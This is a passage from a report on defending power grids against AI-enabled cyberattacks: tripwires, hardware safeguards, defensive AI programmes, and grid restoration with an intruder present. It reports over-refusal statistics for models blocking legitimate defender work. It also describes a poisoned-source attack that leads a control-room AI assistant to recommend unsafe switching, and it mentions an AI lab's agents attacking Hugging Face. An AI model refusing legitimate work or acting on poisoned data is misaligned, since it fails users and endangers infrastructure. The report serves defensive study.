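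Staff can also set cheap tripwires by placing a fake login or a dummy controller where no legitimate user would go and treating any contact with it as an alarm. The NCSC says that tripwires also waste an agent's time and attempts. Help Net Security reports that Ireland's cyber agency expects current attack tools to run into tripwires because the tools favour speed over stealth. Attackers could tell their agents to be more careful, but that would slow the agents down and give defenders more time.

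Someone still has to read the alerts, and a small utility may have no security team. Two thirds of security teams spend a full day a week just combining data from separate products, according to Elastic, a security firm that sells tools for this work. CISA advises keeping logs on a separate, protected system, so an intruder cannot erase them before somebody looks.

### Deciding before the alarm

An alert can arrive within seconds, but Roth says deciding to take a running system offline can still take an hour. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that Elastic found attackers used stolen logins on average eight minutes after the first infection.

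These times can be compared using a simple rule. Defenders stop an intruder in time if

P > D + R

where P is how long the remaining barriers hold, D is how long the defenders take to notice, and R is how long they take to act. Suppose the barriers hold for five hours, about the time of the fastest Zero Energy run. If staff notice within an hour and decide within another, they have three hours to spare. If the alert arrives on Friday night and nobody reads it until Saturday morning, the intruder has already won. Good barriers and quick responders can partly substitute for each other, so a utility that cannot afford a night shift has more reason to buy hardware barriers.

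Most of R is spent finding someone with the authority to decide. CISA recommends naming the people who may act, and agreeing on their actions and testing them, in advance. Control systems need particular care because the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack, as Rik Ferguson of Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. ITPro Today's *Why Relying on IT Security Strategies Puts ICS Environments at Risk* makes a similar point about copying office security procedures into a plant.

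Cutting the link between the office and the control network is the safest action to approve in advance. The plant keeps running, though the company loses some reports and billing data for a while. A duty operator, or even an automatic system, could do this immediately. Disconnecting a running turbine's controller may stop the turbine, so an engineer should make that decision.

Lee and Conway suggest rehearsing two or three past attacks and the one the company's engineers fear most. Nearly every power company should rehearse both Ukrainian blackouts, even if its equipment uses different communication protocols, because the attackers aimed to control circuit breakers and would adapt to whatever they found.

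### Equipment that limits the damage

The measures so far all try to keep false commands away from equipment. Engineers can also design equipment so that a false command does little harm. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed this approach, called cyber-informed engineering, and the Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. In a 2007 test, the laboratory had shown that false commands alone could wreck a large diesel generator.

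Its method starts with the physical result that would harm the owner most, such as a ruined transformer. Engineers then work out which systems an attacker would need to control to cause it, and change the design so that the result can't happen even if the attacker controls all of them. The protection therefore doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is.

Engineers can limit the harm from a false command by choosing a pump that can't deliver a large overdose. Suppose a water plant treats 10 million litres a day and normally adds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, or 10 kilograms a day. If its chlorine pump can deliver 200 kilograms a day, a false command could raise the dose to twenty times the normal level. If the pump can deliver at most 40 kilograms, the dose at full speed is 4 milligrams per litre, which is the American limit for a yearly average. Engineers can also wire the pump so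 that it runs only while the main water pump does. An attacker could still stop the dosing, but the storage tanks give staff who test the water by hand some time to notice.

A large transformer needs more protection because it can take years to replace. The main dangers to it are overheating and internal faults. In the design below, the devices in the middle column are wired directly to the fans and breakers, and no one can change them over a network.

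| What the false commands try to do | What prevents it | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cooling fans off | A thermostat on the transformer starts the fans | The transformer runs warm for a while |
| Keep it connected while it overheats | A second thermostat, set higher, opens the breakers | The transformer disconnects |
| Blind the digital relays during an internal fault | A mechanical relay reacts to gas or a surge of oil and opens the breakers | The transformer disconnects with less damage than if the fault had continued |
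| Reconnect it before anyone has checked it | A lockout device holds the breakers open until someone resets it by hand | The transformer stays off until a crew arrives |

Gas relays have protected transformers for about a century, and many transformers still have one. The remaining work is to make sure that nobody has replaced the old wiring with a link through a computer, and to test devices that may not have operated for ten years. These devices cost very little compared with the transformer.

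The design does reduce reliability. A faulty thermostat can disconnect a healthy transformer, and a crew then has to drive out to reset the lockout. An attacker might also disconnect many transformers, which could black out a region. But crews could bring undamaged transformers back within hours or days, so the design blocks much of the route GovAI examined, in which physical damage causes a week-long blackout.

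Industrial plants also use safety systems, which are separate controllers that only shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. They help only if they are truly independent. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers with malware known as Trisis. An error in the attack made the controllers shut the plant down, which is how investigators found the intruders. The controllers had a physical key that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes.

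Utilities could require an engineer to turn a physical key at the substation before anyone can change a relay's settings. This is among the best defences against an attacker that can't act physically. Many utilities won't like the extra trips, so a reasonable compromise might be to require the visit only for relays that protect the equipment that is hardest to replace.

### Solar panels, batteries and data centres

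A growing share of the grid's equipment is not owned by utilities. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025), a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, counts more than five million solar installations in the United States. The Department of Energy projected about 380 GW of small, scattered resources for 2025, including batteries and solar panels.

Stockton argues that this could make the grid sturdier because an attacker who wants a national blackout would have to disrupt far more places, and because batteries could help restart the grid and supply hospitals and military bases first. He adds that the country still needs large power plants. In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, Krejsa makes a related case for newer equipment, which manufacturers can update when threats change, unlike a relay from the 1980s. A modern grid can also isolate a disturbance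 before it spreads.

Scattered devices may share a flaw, a manufacturer or an operator, which weakens the argument. Stockton warns that attackers could then halt production in several regions at once. He says aggregators, the companies that control many customers' devices together, typically have little or no security expertise. Losing just 1 percent of 380 GW would remove 3.8 GW, more than the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's planners prepare for.

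The protection depends on how many separate control systems an attacker has to defeat. Suppose a region's batteries belong to 50 fleets, each with its own control system, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of taking over each fleet. The chance of taking over all 50 is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. If one company's servers control every fleet, the chance is 90 percent. An attacker would rarely need all 50, so the half-percent figure understates the risk, but the comparison holds. Many small power sources make a grid sturdier only where their owners also keep the control systems separate.

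The servers that send security updates can be one of these shared points. Krejsa notes that American energy companies depend heavily on Chinese components, and he considers batteries a harder case than the software that coordinates them. Reuters reported in 2025 that inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China in November 2024, but it could not establish how many.

In the Polish attack, the wind and solar farms kept producing power after attackers cut their communications, because their turbines and inverters did not need outside instructions. This suggests designing devices to carry on with safe settings stored inside them when they lose their connection or get a command outside fixed limits. The safeguard only works if attackers can't change the devices' software remotely.

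Sudden changes in demand can endanger the grid as much as a loss of supply. Stockton expects attackers to gain more chances to switch electric-car chargers and other connected devices on or off together, which would unbalance supply and demand. Britain requires new home chargers to add a random delay, normally up to ten minutes, before they respond to a signal. If 3 GW of chargers started at once, frequency would drop as if a large plant had failed. If they started at random times over ten minutes, demand would rise by about 5 MW per second, which power plants can follow.

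Data centres concentrate a large demand for power in a few buildings, and whoever controls their software partly controls that demand, because it depends on what the processors are doing. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led data centres drawing about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, according to NERC. No attacker was involved and the grid coped. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) lists large AI data centres among the emerging challenges for grid security. As a condition of connection, utilities can require a data centre to limit how fast its demand changes, and they can enforce the limit with equipment at the connection that the data centre's staff cannot alter.

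### AI tools inside the control room

Utilities may also bring an AI system inside all their barriers by buying one. *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a plausible case in which a transmission operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, maintenance records and notices from suppliers. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks correct but is unsafe. A tired operator handling many alarms accepts it. The action strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other programs reuse the false information.

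Segmentation would not stop this attack, because the attacker never logs in to the control system and a trusted employee carries out the harmful command. Several utilities might also use the same model, in which case one flaw would affect otherwise unconnected companies.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, calls for clear procedures that keep a human involved in decisions. It also warns that models can drift over time, as when a pump wears and the model no longer matches the plant, and that AI tools can bypass safety processes.

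Human approval is a weak safeguard by itself, as the example of the tired operator shows. Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment, which also limits the assistant's permissions, connections and possible effects, and makes its actions reversible. Control rooms already have software that tests how the grid would handle the loss of a line, and operators could use it to check a proposed switching action. This check is independent only if the assistant cannot edit the software's input data.

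A one-way gateway would enforce the limit physically. The assistant could run on the office side, where it could see a live copy of the plant's readings and advise engineers but would have no way to send a command. This would be enough for forecasting demand or planning maintenance. Utilities that want AI to operate the grid directly couldn't use this setup and would have to rely on permissions set in software.

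Staff can undo these precautions by pasting plant data into a public chatbot while looking for a fault. Thapa and colleagues call this unapproved use shadow AI. A ban is hard to enforce at night in a remote control room, so giving staff an approved tool with few permissions is probably safer than giving them no tool.

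## Can defenders use the same AI systems to fix the weaknesses first?

An AI model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected defenders early access to their strongest hacking models, so the defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers had comparable models. The defenders have found thousands of flaws, but fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them, especially in the equipment that runs a power grid.

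### Why the race is slower in a power plant

When a researcher reports a flaw, the software's maker writes a patch for users to install. Researchers usually keep the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch changed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AI has shortened the time they need to build an attack once a flaw is public. Publishing a patch can therefore endanger users who can't install it quickly.

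Owners of operational technology often can't fix the weaknesses first. Besides waiting for a planned outage, they may need the manufacturer's help and a regulator's approval. The resulting delay is months or years, according to POWER magazine. Some old devices never get a patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or gone out of business.

The average number of known flaws waiting for a fix is

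n · w

where n is the number of new flaws per year and w the average wait in years. Suppose researchers find 20 flaws a year in a plant's equipment, and the plant installs every patch at its yearly outage. Each flaw waits six months on average, so about ten are open at any time. If AI raises the number found to 200 a year, about 100 are open, although the plant works as diligently as before. To get back to ten, it would have to install patches every five weeks.

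The flaws existed before anyone found them, so the plant is not ten times as vulnerable, but attackers no longer have to find the flaws on their own.

Patches also don't help when a device accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. When the consultancy Booz Allen had AI models attack a laboratory version of a factory, the models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

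### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a group of companies search their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not ready to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were of high or critical severity.

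Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts 97 patches for 1,596 reported findings of any severity.

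In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds the low number of patches strange and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. The number is less strange than he suggests, since many of the reports were only weeks old and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. His complaint about secrecy is fair, because outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000, but Anthropic couldn't publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers.

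Companies that control their own code fixed flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's public code-scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws. A maker of relays or controllers could probably fix its code at a similar pace, but its customers would still have to install the patches.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power and water. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says many are vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Including them is sensible because one fix at a vendor can protect hundreds of utilities. But ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the new partners. No utility or maker of grid equipment appears to have published results since.

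### Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access, according to the company's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers its mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised hacking models to approved organisations. About 2,000 organisations, including security companies and police forces, had access by September.

On 3 September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for operators of essential services such as water systems and electric grids. OpenAI wants them to use the subsidy within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility could use its credit to find flaws in a power plant and still be waiting for the next yearly outage to fix them when the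 offer ends.

OpenAI has also started a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that shares threat information with thousands of American public bodies, including utilities. The pilot offers training and hands-on help to a first group of unstated size. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has pitched the programme to power companies including Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern and NextEra, none of which answered Politico's questions. The meetings began on 20 July, while OpenAI was dealing with its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

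In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, and at first offered it only to selected Red customers. It also released tools in which some agents look for flaws and others write patches. Engineers review the patches, and agents then test whether the original attack still works (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, 2026).

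AI-written patches need review because they are not yet reliable. The Hacker News cites research showing that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 can struggle to fix a flaw completely or to avoid adding a new one.

### Results close to the grid

The result closest to grid equipment comes from a laboratory test in which Dragos placed a Daybreak Red model on the network of a mock power plant and gave it almost no information. The model distinguished the industrial devices from the office machines and found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage data from protective relays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The flaws could expose the relays' settings. Such software normally runs on an engineer's computer, so a utility could probably update it without switching anything off.

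The best example of a finished repair comes from Poland. CERT Polska, which investigated the December 2025 attacks, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software of a common make of router. The manufacturer released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. CERT Polska's staff directed the search and tested every finding on real devices.

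Water utilities have used the models too. After the attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credit and help. OpenAI says teams checked code and settings and confirmed fixes while the water kept running, but it has not named the utilities or described what they fixed.

### Work that needs no outage

Defenders can also use AI on tasks that don't involve changing equipment. One is adversary emulation, in which defenders re-enact an attack to see whether their protections stop it. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government lab, tried to speed this up with Claude Sonnet 4 on a model water treatment plant with real control equipment. They gave Claude a set of ready-made tools and described the attack in ordinary language, and Claude turned the description into a series of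 actions on the network.

PNNL estimates that rebuilding an attack this way took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of the tools failed to get past a Windows protection, Claude switched to another known method. Because rebuilding takes hours, defenders can change a firewall rule, run the same attack again the same day, and see whether the change worked.

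The three-hour figure is the laboratory's own estimate, and the researchers did not time a human team on the same task. They had also built the tools beforehand, which most utilities could not do. The method tests defences against attacks that somebody has already described, so it would not reveal new kinds of attack.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods of searching for mistakes in the institute's own cloud system, the rented computers on which its researchers work. For two weeks, staff had several models attack a copy of the system that held no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access.

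| Method | Result | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the source code | Most reports of serious problems, many of them exaggerated | Low at first, highest overall |
| Agent attacks the copy by itself | A five-step route to other users' data | Engineers had to build the test |
| Researcher directs the model and approves each action | The same route | A researcher's time throughout |

One model found the five-step route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers, who fixed it, thought routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it.

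Utilities could learn more from this exercise than from the large counts of software flaws. The problems were mostly wrong settings, which an owner can correct without waiting for a manufacturer. A forgotten firewall exception between an office and a control room is a similar mistake. But AISI worked on a copy, and few utilities have a copy of their control network. An agent probing the live network could stop a machine, so most utilities should start with their office networks and the gateways between those and the control network.

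AI can also analyse logs. Amazon's cloud business says its system has cut the average time its engineers spend on this from six hours to seven minutes, POWER magazine reports. A similar system would help a utility whose alerts pile up overnight, though Amazon has far more data and staff to build one.

### Choosing what to fix first

A plant with 100 open flaws and one outage a year in which to fix them needs to know which ones matter most. Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, tested two automatic ways to identify the most important flaws, using a reconstruction of one of the Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015. The team came from Aalto University in Finland and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

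Lockheed Martin's method trains software agents by trial and error to find the sequence of steps most likely to reach a goal. Aalto's method draws a map of every route through the network and gives each step a probability. For a program with several flaws, the chance that an attacker gets in through at least one is

1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

where each e is how easy one flaw is to use, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then treated one device at a time as perfectly secure and measured how much the expected damage fell.

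The formula shows why an attacker can still be likely to succeed after partial patching. If a program has ten flaws, each with e = 0.3, the attacker's chance of success is 97 percent. Patching five of the flaws lowers it to 83 percent, while cutting the connection to the program lowers it to zero.

Both methods found the attack routes in the incident record, and the control systems turned out to be the most important devices to secure. This match is limited evidence that the methods work. The real network's layout was never public, so the team assumed one, and it assumed that every connected device could be reached without obstruction. Lockheed Martin's agents could use only techniques already associated with the group blamed for the attack. Aalto's map counts software flaws, but the 2015 intruders relied heavily on stolen passwords. The methods could still help a utility that knows its own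 network rank its repairs, but they have not been shown to predict an attack nobody has seen.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders know their own networks, can test them openly, and for now have better models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In the Frenos study, the best commercial models planned industrial attacks far better than open-weight ones, which suggests that defenders still had some of their lead in October. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that giving defenders these abilities first is one of the most effective responses. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI.

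A lead of 6 to 12 months is short for equipment that is patched once a year. It also does little for utilities that can't act on the findings. At AISI, the most experienced engineers had to separate the real problems from the noise, and a small utility may have nobody who can do that. Meserole himself singles out small water and energy operators as especially exposed.

The argument that attackers need only one gap is stronger for a small utility than for the whole grid. Suppose an attacker must succeed at each of 30 sites to cause a long blackout and has a 90 percent chance at each. The chance of succeeding at all of them is about 4 percent. If AI helps defenders lower the chance at each site to 60 percent, the overall chance falls below one in a million, even though an attack on any one site would still probably succeed. This calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, which they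 wouldn't if they all used the same faulty device.

Refusals can also hold defenders back. A request to reproduce an attack looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or an investigator. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Some researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Loosening the limits for everyone would help attackers too, so utilities, or the security firms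 they would call in an emergency, should apply for fuller access before they need it.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* concludes that AI will not strengthen defences automatically and that attackers could outpace defenders during the transition. It adds that the strongest defensive results still come from pilots and controlled settings. For old industrial equipment, the transition could last as long as the equipment stays in use. AI will probably favour attackers of this equipment for the next few years, except where owners use AI to find mistakes they can correct themselves. New equipment is more promising because manufacturers can remove flaws before shipping it.

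### What would settle the question

Counts of flaws don't show whether attacks have become harder, so they can't show whether defenders can use the same AI systems to fix the weaknesses first. Tests of attacking agents can't show this either when nobody defends the network, as in Zero Energy.

A trial with real utilities would be more useful. OpenAI and MS-ISAC could randomly choose which utilities in their pilot get help first. After six months, a hired team using the best available AI agents would try to get from each utility's office network to the edge of its control network, where the team would stop. If the team succeeded at 60 percent of the utilities without help and 30 percent of those with it, about 40 utilities in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

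Utilities could also report to a shared body such as MS-ISAC how long published flaws in their control equipment stay unfixed and how long it takes before someone tries to exploit them. If the time to fix a flaw keeps growing relative to the time before an attempted attack, attackers are winning, however many flaws the AI models find.

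## How would a grid be run and restored with an intruder still in its networks?

Responders to a cyberattack usually contain the intruder, remove it and then recover, which is the order CISA (2024) used in a draft national plan for cyber incidents. Grid operators may not be able to follow that order, because checking every relay and computer can take months, while hospitals and water pumps need electricity within days. Operators might have to keep the power on, or restore it, with an intruder still in their networks.

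In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare companies to operate and recover with an intruder still in their networks. According to TechInformed, CISA tells planners to assume that phone lines, the internet and suppliers may be unreliable, and that intruders may already have some access to the control network. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants companies to be able to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months".

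In *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the US president, already described an outage lasting weeks to months and affecting tens of millions of people. The council expected physical damage, possibly combined with a cyberattack, to make the outage last that long. It wanted households to be able to manage alone for up to two weeks. CISA's plan addresses an earlier stage, when cutting the right connections might still keep the power on.

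### Cutting the links

The most detailed guide is by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), with CISA and other foreign partners. In this guide, a company first lists the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service and the customers, such as military bases, that must keep receiving it. It sets a target for that service, for example in megawatts. Then it records every connection to those systems and builds points where staff can cut them.

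The guide's example is an invented transmission company that isolates itself in five steps. The right-hand column gives the likely cost of each.

| Step | What the company cuts | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logins by staff working elsewhere | Engineers have to travel to the site |
| 2 | Logins from other computers on the site | Staff have to use machines inside the control network |
| 3 | All connections between the control network and other company networks | Live data for billing, planning and trading |
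| 4 | Less important connections to other companies' control systems | Some shared readings |
| 5 | Everything else | Automatic signals to and from neighbours; people use phones or radio |

Companies should decide in advance what triggers each step. Taking the steps over several days suits a slow build-up of political tension, but it would be too slow against an AI agent that can take over an office network in hours. A utility that finds such an agent should probably go straight to the third step.

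Cutting a network's last outside connection shuts out an AI agent whose model runs elsewhere, but programs and altered settings the agent left behind may still take effect, perhaps on a timer.

Hidden dependencies can make isolation fail. A control network may rely on the office network for logins, backups or the correct time, and nobody notices until the link is gone. Some software stops working if it can't contact its supplier to check a licence. The Australian guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems periodically, because testing only one may miss dependencies that the others share. It also recommends keeping the isolation plan on paper, and checking throughout the isolation that machines on the two sides can't reach each other.

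An isolated network slowly becomes less safe in other ways. Its software misses updates, outside experts can't see what is happening in it, and staff bring in files on USB sticks after checking them on a scanner that may also be out of date. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* adds that many utilities can't physically isolate every site. A utility with distant pumps or substations may have to use a phone company's network, which the guide recommends treating as hostile and protecting with strong encryption from a separate device. Encryption stops an attacker from forging commands but not from cutting the line, so each distant site also needs safe settings that work without instructions.

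### Running by hand

After the fifth step, the software that adjusts power plants every few seconds can no longer reach many of them. Governors still respond to frequency changes automatically, and dispatchers phone or radio the plants to correct the remaining deviation. Frequency varies more than usual, and companies have to suspend much of their normal electricity trading.

Crews can switch substation equipment to local control, so that it ignores remote commands. Ukrainian crews restored power this way in 2015. How fast this goes depends on the number of crews. If a region has 300 substations and 40 crews, and each visit takes two hours including travel, the work takes 15 hours. If the crews also spend four hours at each site checking the relays for tampering, it takes 45 hours.

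Dispatchers who lose their control-room software also lose the calculations that show whether the next failure would overload a line. The Information Trust Institute's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) reports that engineers without such software can spend weeks building a model of a large grid by hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that does this in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. A utility could keep such a laptop locked away and offline, out of an intruder's reach, but its results would still depend on readings from the grid.

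Those readings may be false. Walter Weiss, who ran a US research programme on restoring the grid, gave the example of a substation that appears to have power when it does not. Dispatchers would leave the whole area dark because they would think it already had power. A crew with a handheld voltage detector can check, if dispatchers know which readings to doubt.

### Holding parts of the grid as islands

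An island is a part of the grid that has separated from the rest and balances its own supply and demand. Operators can create islands on purpose to keep trouble from spreading, and they build them when restarting a dead grid.

Small islands are fragile because losing one generator can make their frequency fall quickly. If an island with 1 GW of running generation and the same 4-second inertia constant as the 300 GW system used earlier in this report loses a 50 MW generator, its frequency falls by 0.05 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 1), or about 0.38 Hz per second. This is five times as fast as when the 300 GW system loses 3 GW. Operators therefore normally join islands together as soon as each is steady.

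While an intruder is still in the networks, operators have a reason to delay reconnecting the grid's islands, since a collapse in one can't spread to another that has no connection to it. Whether they wait depends on whether they fear a new attack more than an ordinary fault. A utility that has rehearsed running islands for days would have more freedom to choose.

The 2018 advisory council proposed something similar for people. Its community enclaves would bring power, water, food, medical care and communications together in one place, so that nearby residents could stay in their homes through a long outage.

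### Restarting a dead grid

A large power plant needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. Sobczak's report on a 2018 exercise quotes an engineer who said that any generator above about 30 or 40 MW needs a smaller one to start it. A black start therefore begins with small diesel, gas or hydroelectric units. They energise a chain of lines and substations, called a cranking path, to the next plant, which then helps start a bigger one. Operators connect customers in small blocks along the way, because a generator needs some demand to run steadily but too much would stall it.

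The best-measured recent blackout, which involved no attacker, was in Spain and Portugal. Their mainland grids collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation, summarising the official final report of March 2026, says both countries lost all their demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

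A cascade of rising voltage and generator disconnections caused the blackout, not a shortage of generation or an overloaded line. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says rising voltage had never before been part of such a cascade in continental Europe. Voltage, like frequency, has to stay within limits. Lightly loaded lines push it up, and generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth without doing any work. That day the grid had oscillations, weak points in its voltage control, and power plants that cut their output quickly. Voltage rose, generators disconnected, and voltage rose further.

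The cascade in the 2025 Iberian blackout took about 90 seconds. Automatic load shedding started only in the last few seconds, according to an online chronology, *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Load shedding had saved the European grid in 2006, but it is meant for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. Dispatchers could not have done much in 90 seconds either.

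Recovery took far longer. The times below come from the same chronology, from Power Peak Digest and from Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:44 | A high-voltage line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | The link to Morocco is live again |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | The first Portuguese black-start plant starts |
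| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | All Spanish transmission substations have power |
| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) credits hydroelectric plants and the links with France and Morocco for helping Spain restore power. A true black start would have no such outside links. Even with this help, some black-start units failed to start, and several local network companies and large customers had trouble communicating, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. The final report calls for regular black-start tests, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. American rules already require a test of each unit at least every three years, but a test on a normal day can miss problems. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, many black-start units broke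 down or ran short of fuel.

Even if all 50 million people had waited 16 hours, that would be 0.8 billion person-hours, about a twentieth of the total in GovAI's $100 billion scenario. To match that scenario, an attacker who blacked out all of Spain and Portugal would also have to keep operators from restoring power, as they did that night, for days.

### What an intruder would change

The operators who restored power in 2025 could trust their screens and switches, and nobody was trying to cause another collapse. An intruder who still had access to the networks could undo the restoration work.

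Suppose a restoration needs T hours without interruption, the intruder causes a new collapse every m hours on average, and each collapse sends the operators back to the beginning. If the collapses come at random, the average time to finish is

m · (e^(T/m) − 1)

where e is about 2.718. For a 16-hour restoration with a collapse every 16 hours, this gives a little over 27 hours. With a collapse every four hours, it gives 214 hours, or about nine days. An intruder who interrupts often enough could turn an overnight repair into the week-long blackout that GovAI studied.

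The operators' best response is to restore the grid in stages and secure each one, so that a collapse undoes only the stage in progress. If they can divide the work into four stages of four hours, the average restoration time falls from 214 hours to 27. They could secure each stage by switching restored substations to local control, disconnecting them from the network, and keeping finished islands apart until crews have checked them. Spending extra hours on this before the restart could save days afterwards.

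A neighbouring country could still supply power with every data link cut, because the power lines between countries carry electricity and no commands. It might first want assurances that the restored area would stay up, since repeated collapses there would cause sudden swings on its own grid.

An attacker could also exploit the confusion by using AI to imitate a dispatcher's voice. The usual advice to call back on a known number fails if the phones are down. Control rooms could agree on code words in advance and keep them on paper, with each word valid for one instruction.

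### How long backup power lasts

Every extra day of restoration uses up batteries and fuel. Arrangements vary widely between companies, and the figures here are common American ones.

| Service | Typical backup |
|---|---|
| Mobile phone masts | A few hours of battery; some have generators |
| Home phones that use the internet | 8 hours, or 24, if the customer bought a battery |
| Telephone exchanges | Batteries and generators, often for several days |
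| Substation controls | Batteries for roughly 8 to 24 hours |
| Town water | Tanks for perhaps a day; longer with generators |
| Hospitals | Generators, often with fuel for two to four days |

American hospitals have to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but they don't have to store four days of fuel and may plan to move patients instead. Most hospitals have enough backup power for an outage like the Iberian one, but many phone masts don't. Substation batteries matter most for the restart, because the relays and breakers run on them. Once the batteries are flat, a crew has to bring a generator before anyone can switch the substation safely.

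After the first few days, generators depend on fuel deliveries. Depots need electricity to pump fuel, and many customers may have contracts with the same supplier. If a city has 60 generators that each need a delivery every two days, it needs 30 deliveries a day. Two tankers making five each would cover a third of them. The Australian guide warns of this competition for fuel. Customers would also compete for spare parts, water-treatment chemicals and repair specialists. A city could decide in advance who gets fuel first.

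To restart the grid, utilities need communications that don't rely on the public network, such as their own radio and fibre-optic cables, and satellite phones with charged batteries. The advisory council asked in 2018 for a self-powered emergency communications system that every sector could use.

### Spare transformers

Spares matter if the intruder has destroyed large transformers, which take years to replace. In a 2012 trial, the US government and industry moved three specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. But the design was chosen for quick transport and suits only some sites.

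Crews shouldn't connect a spare until they know why the first transformer failed. If a false relay setting caused the failure, the same setting could destroy the spare too. Hard-wired protection that opens the breakers without a computer would let them connect the spare sooner.

### Rebuilding the computers

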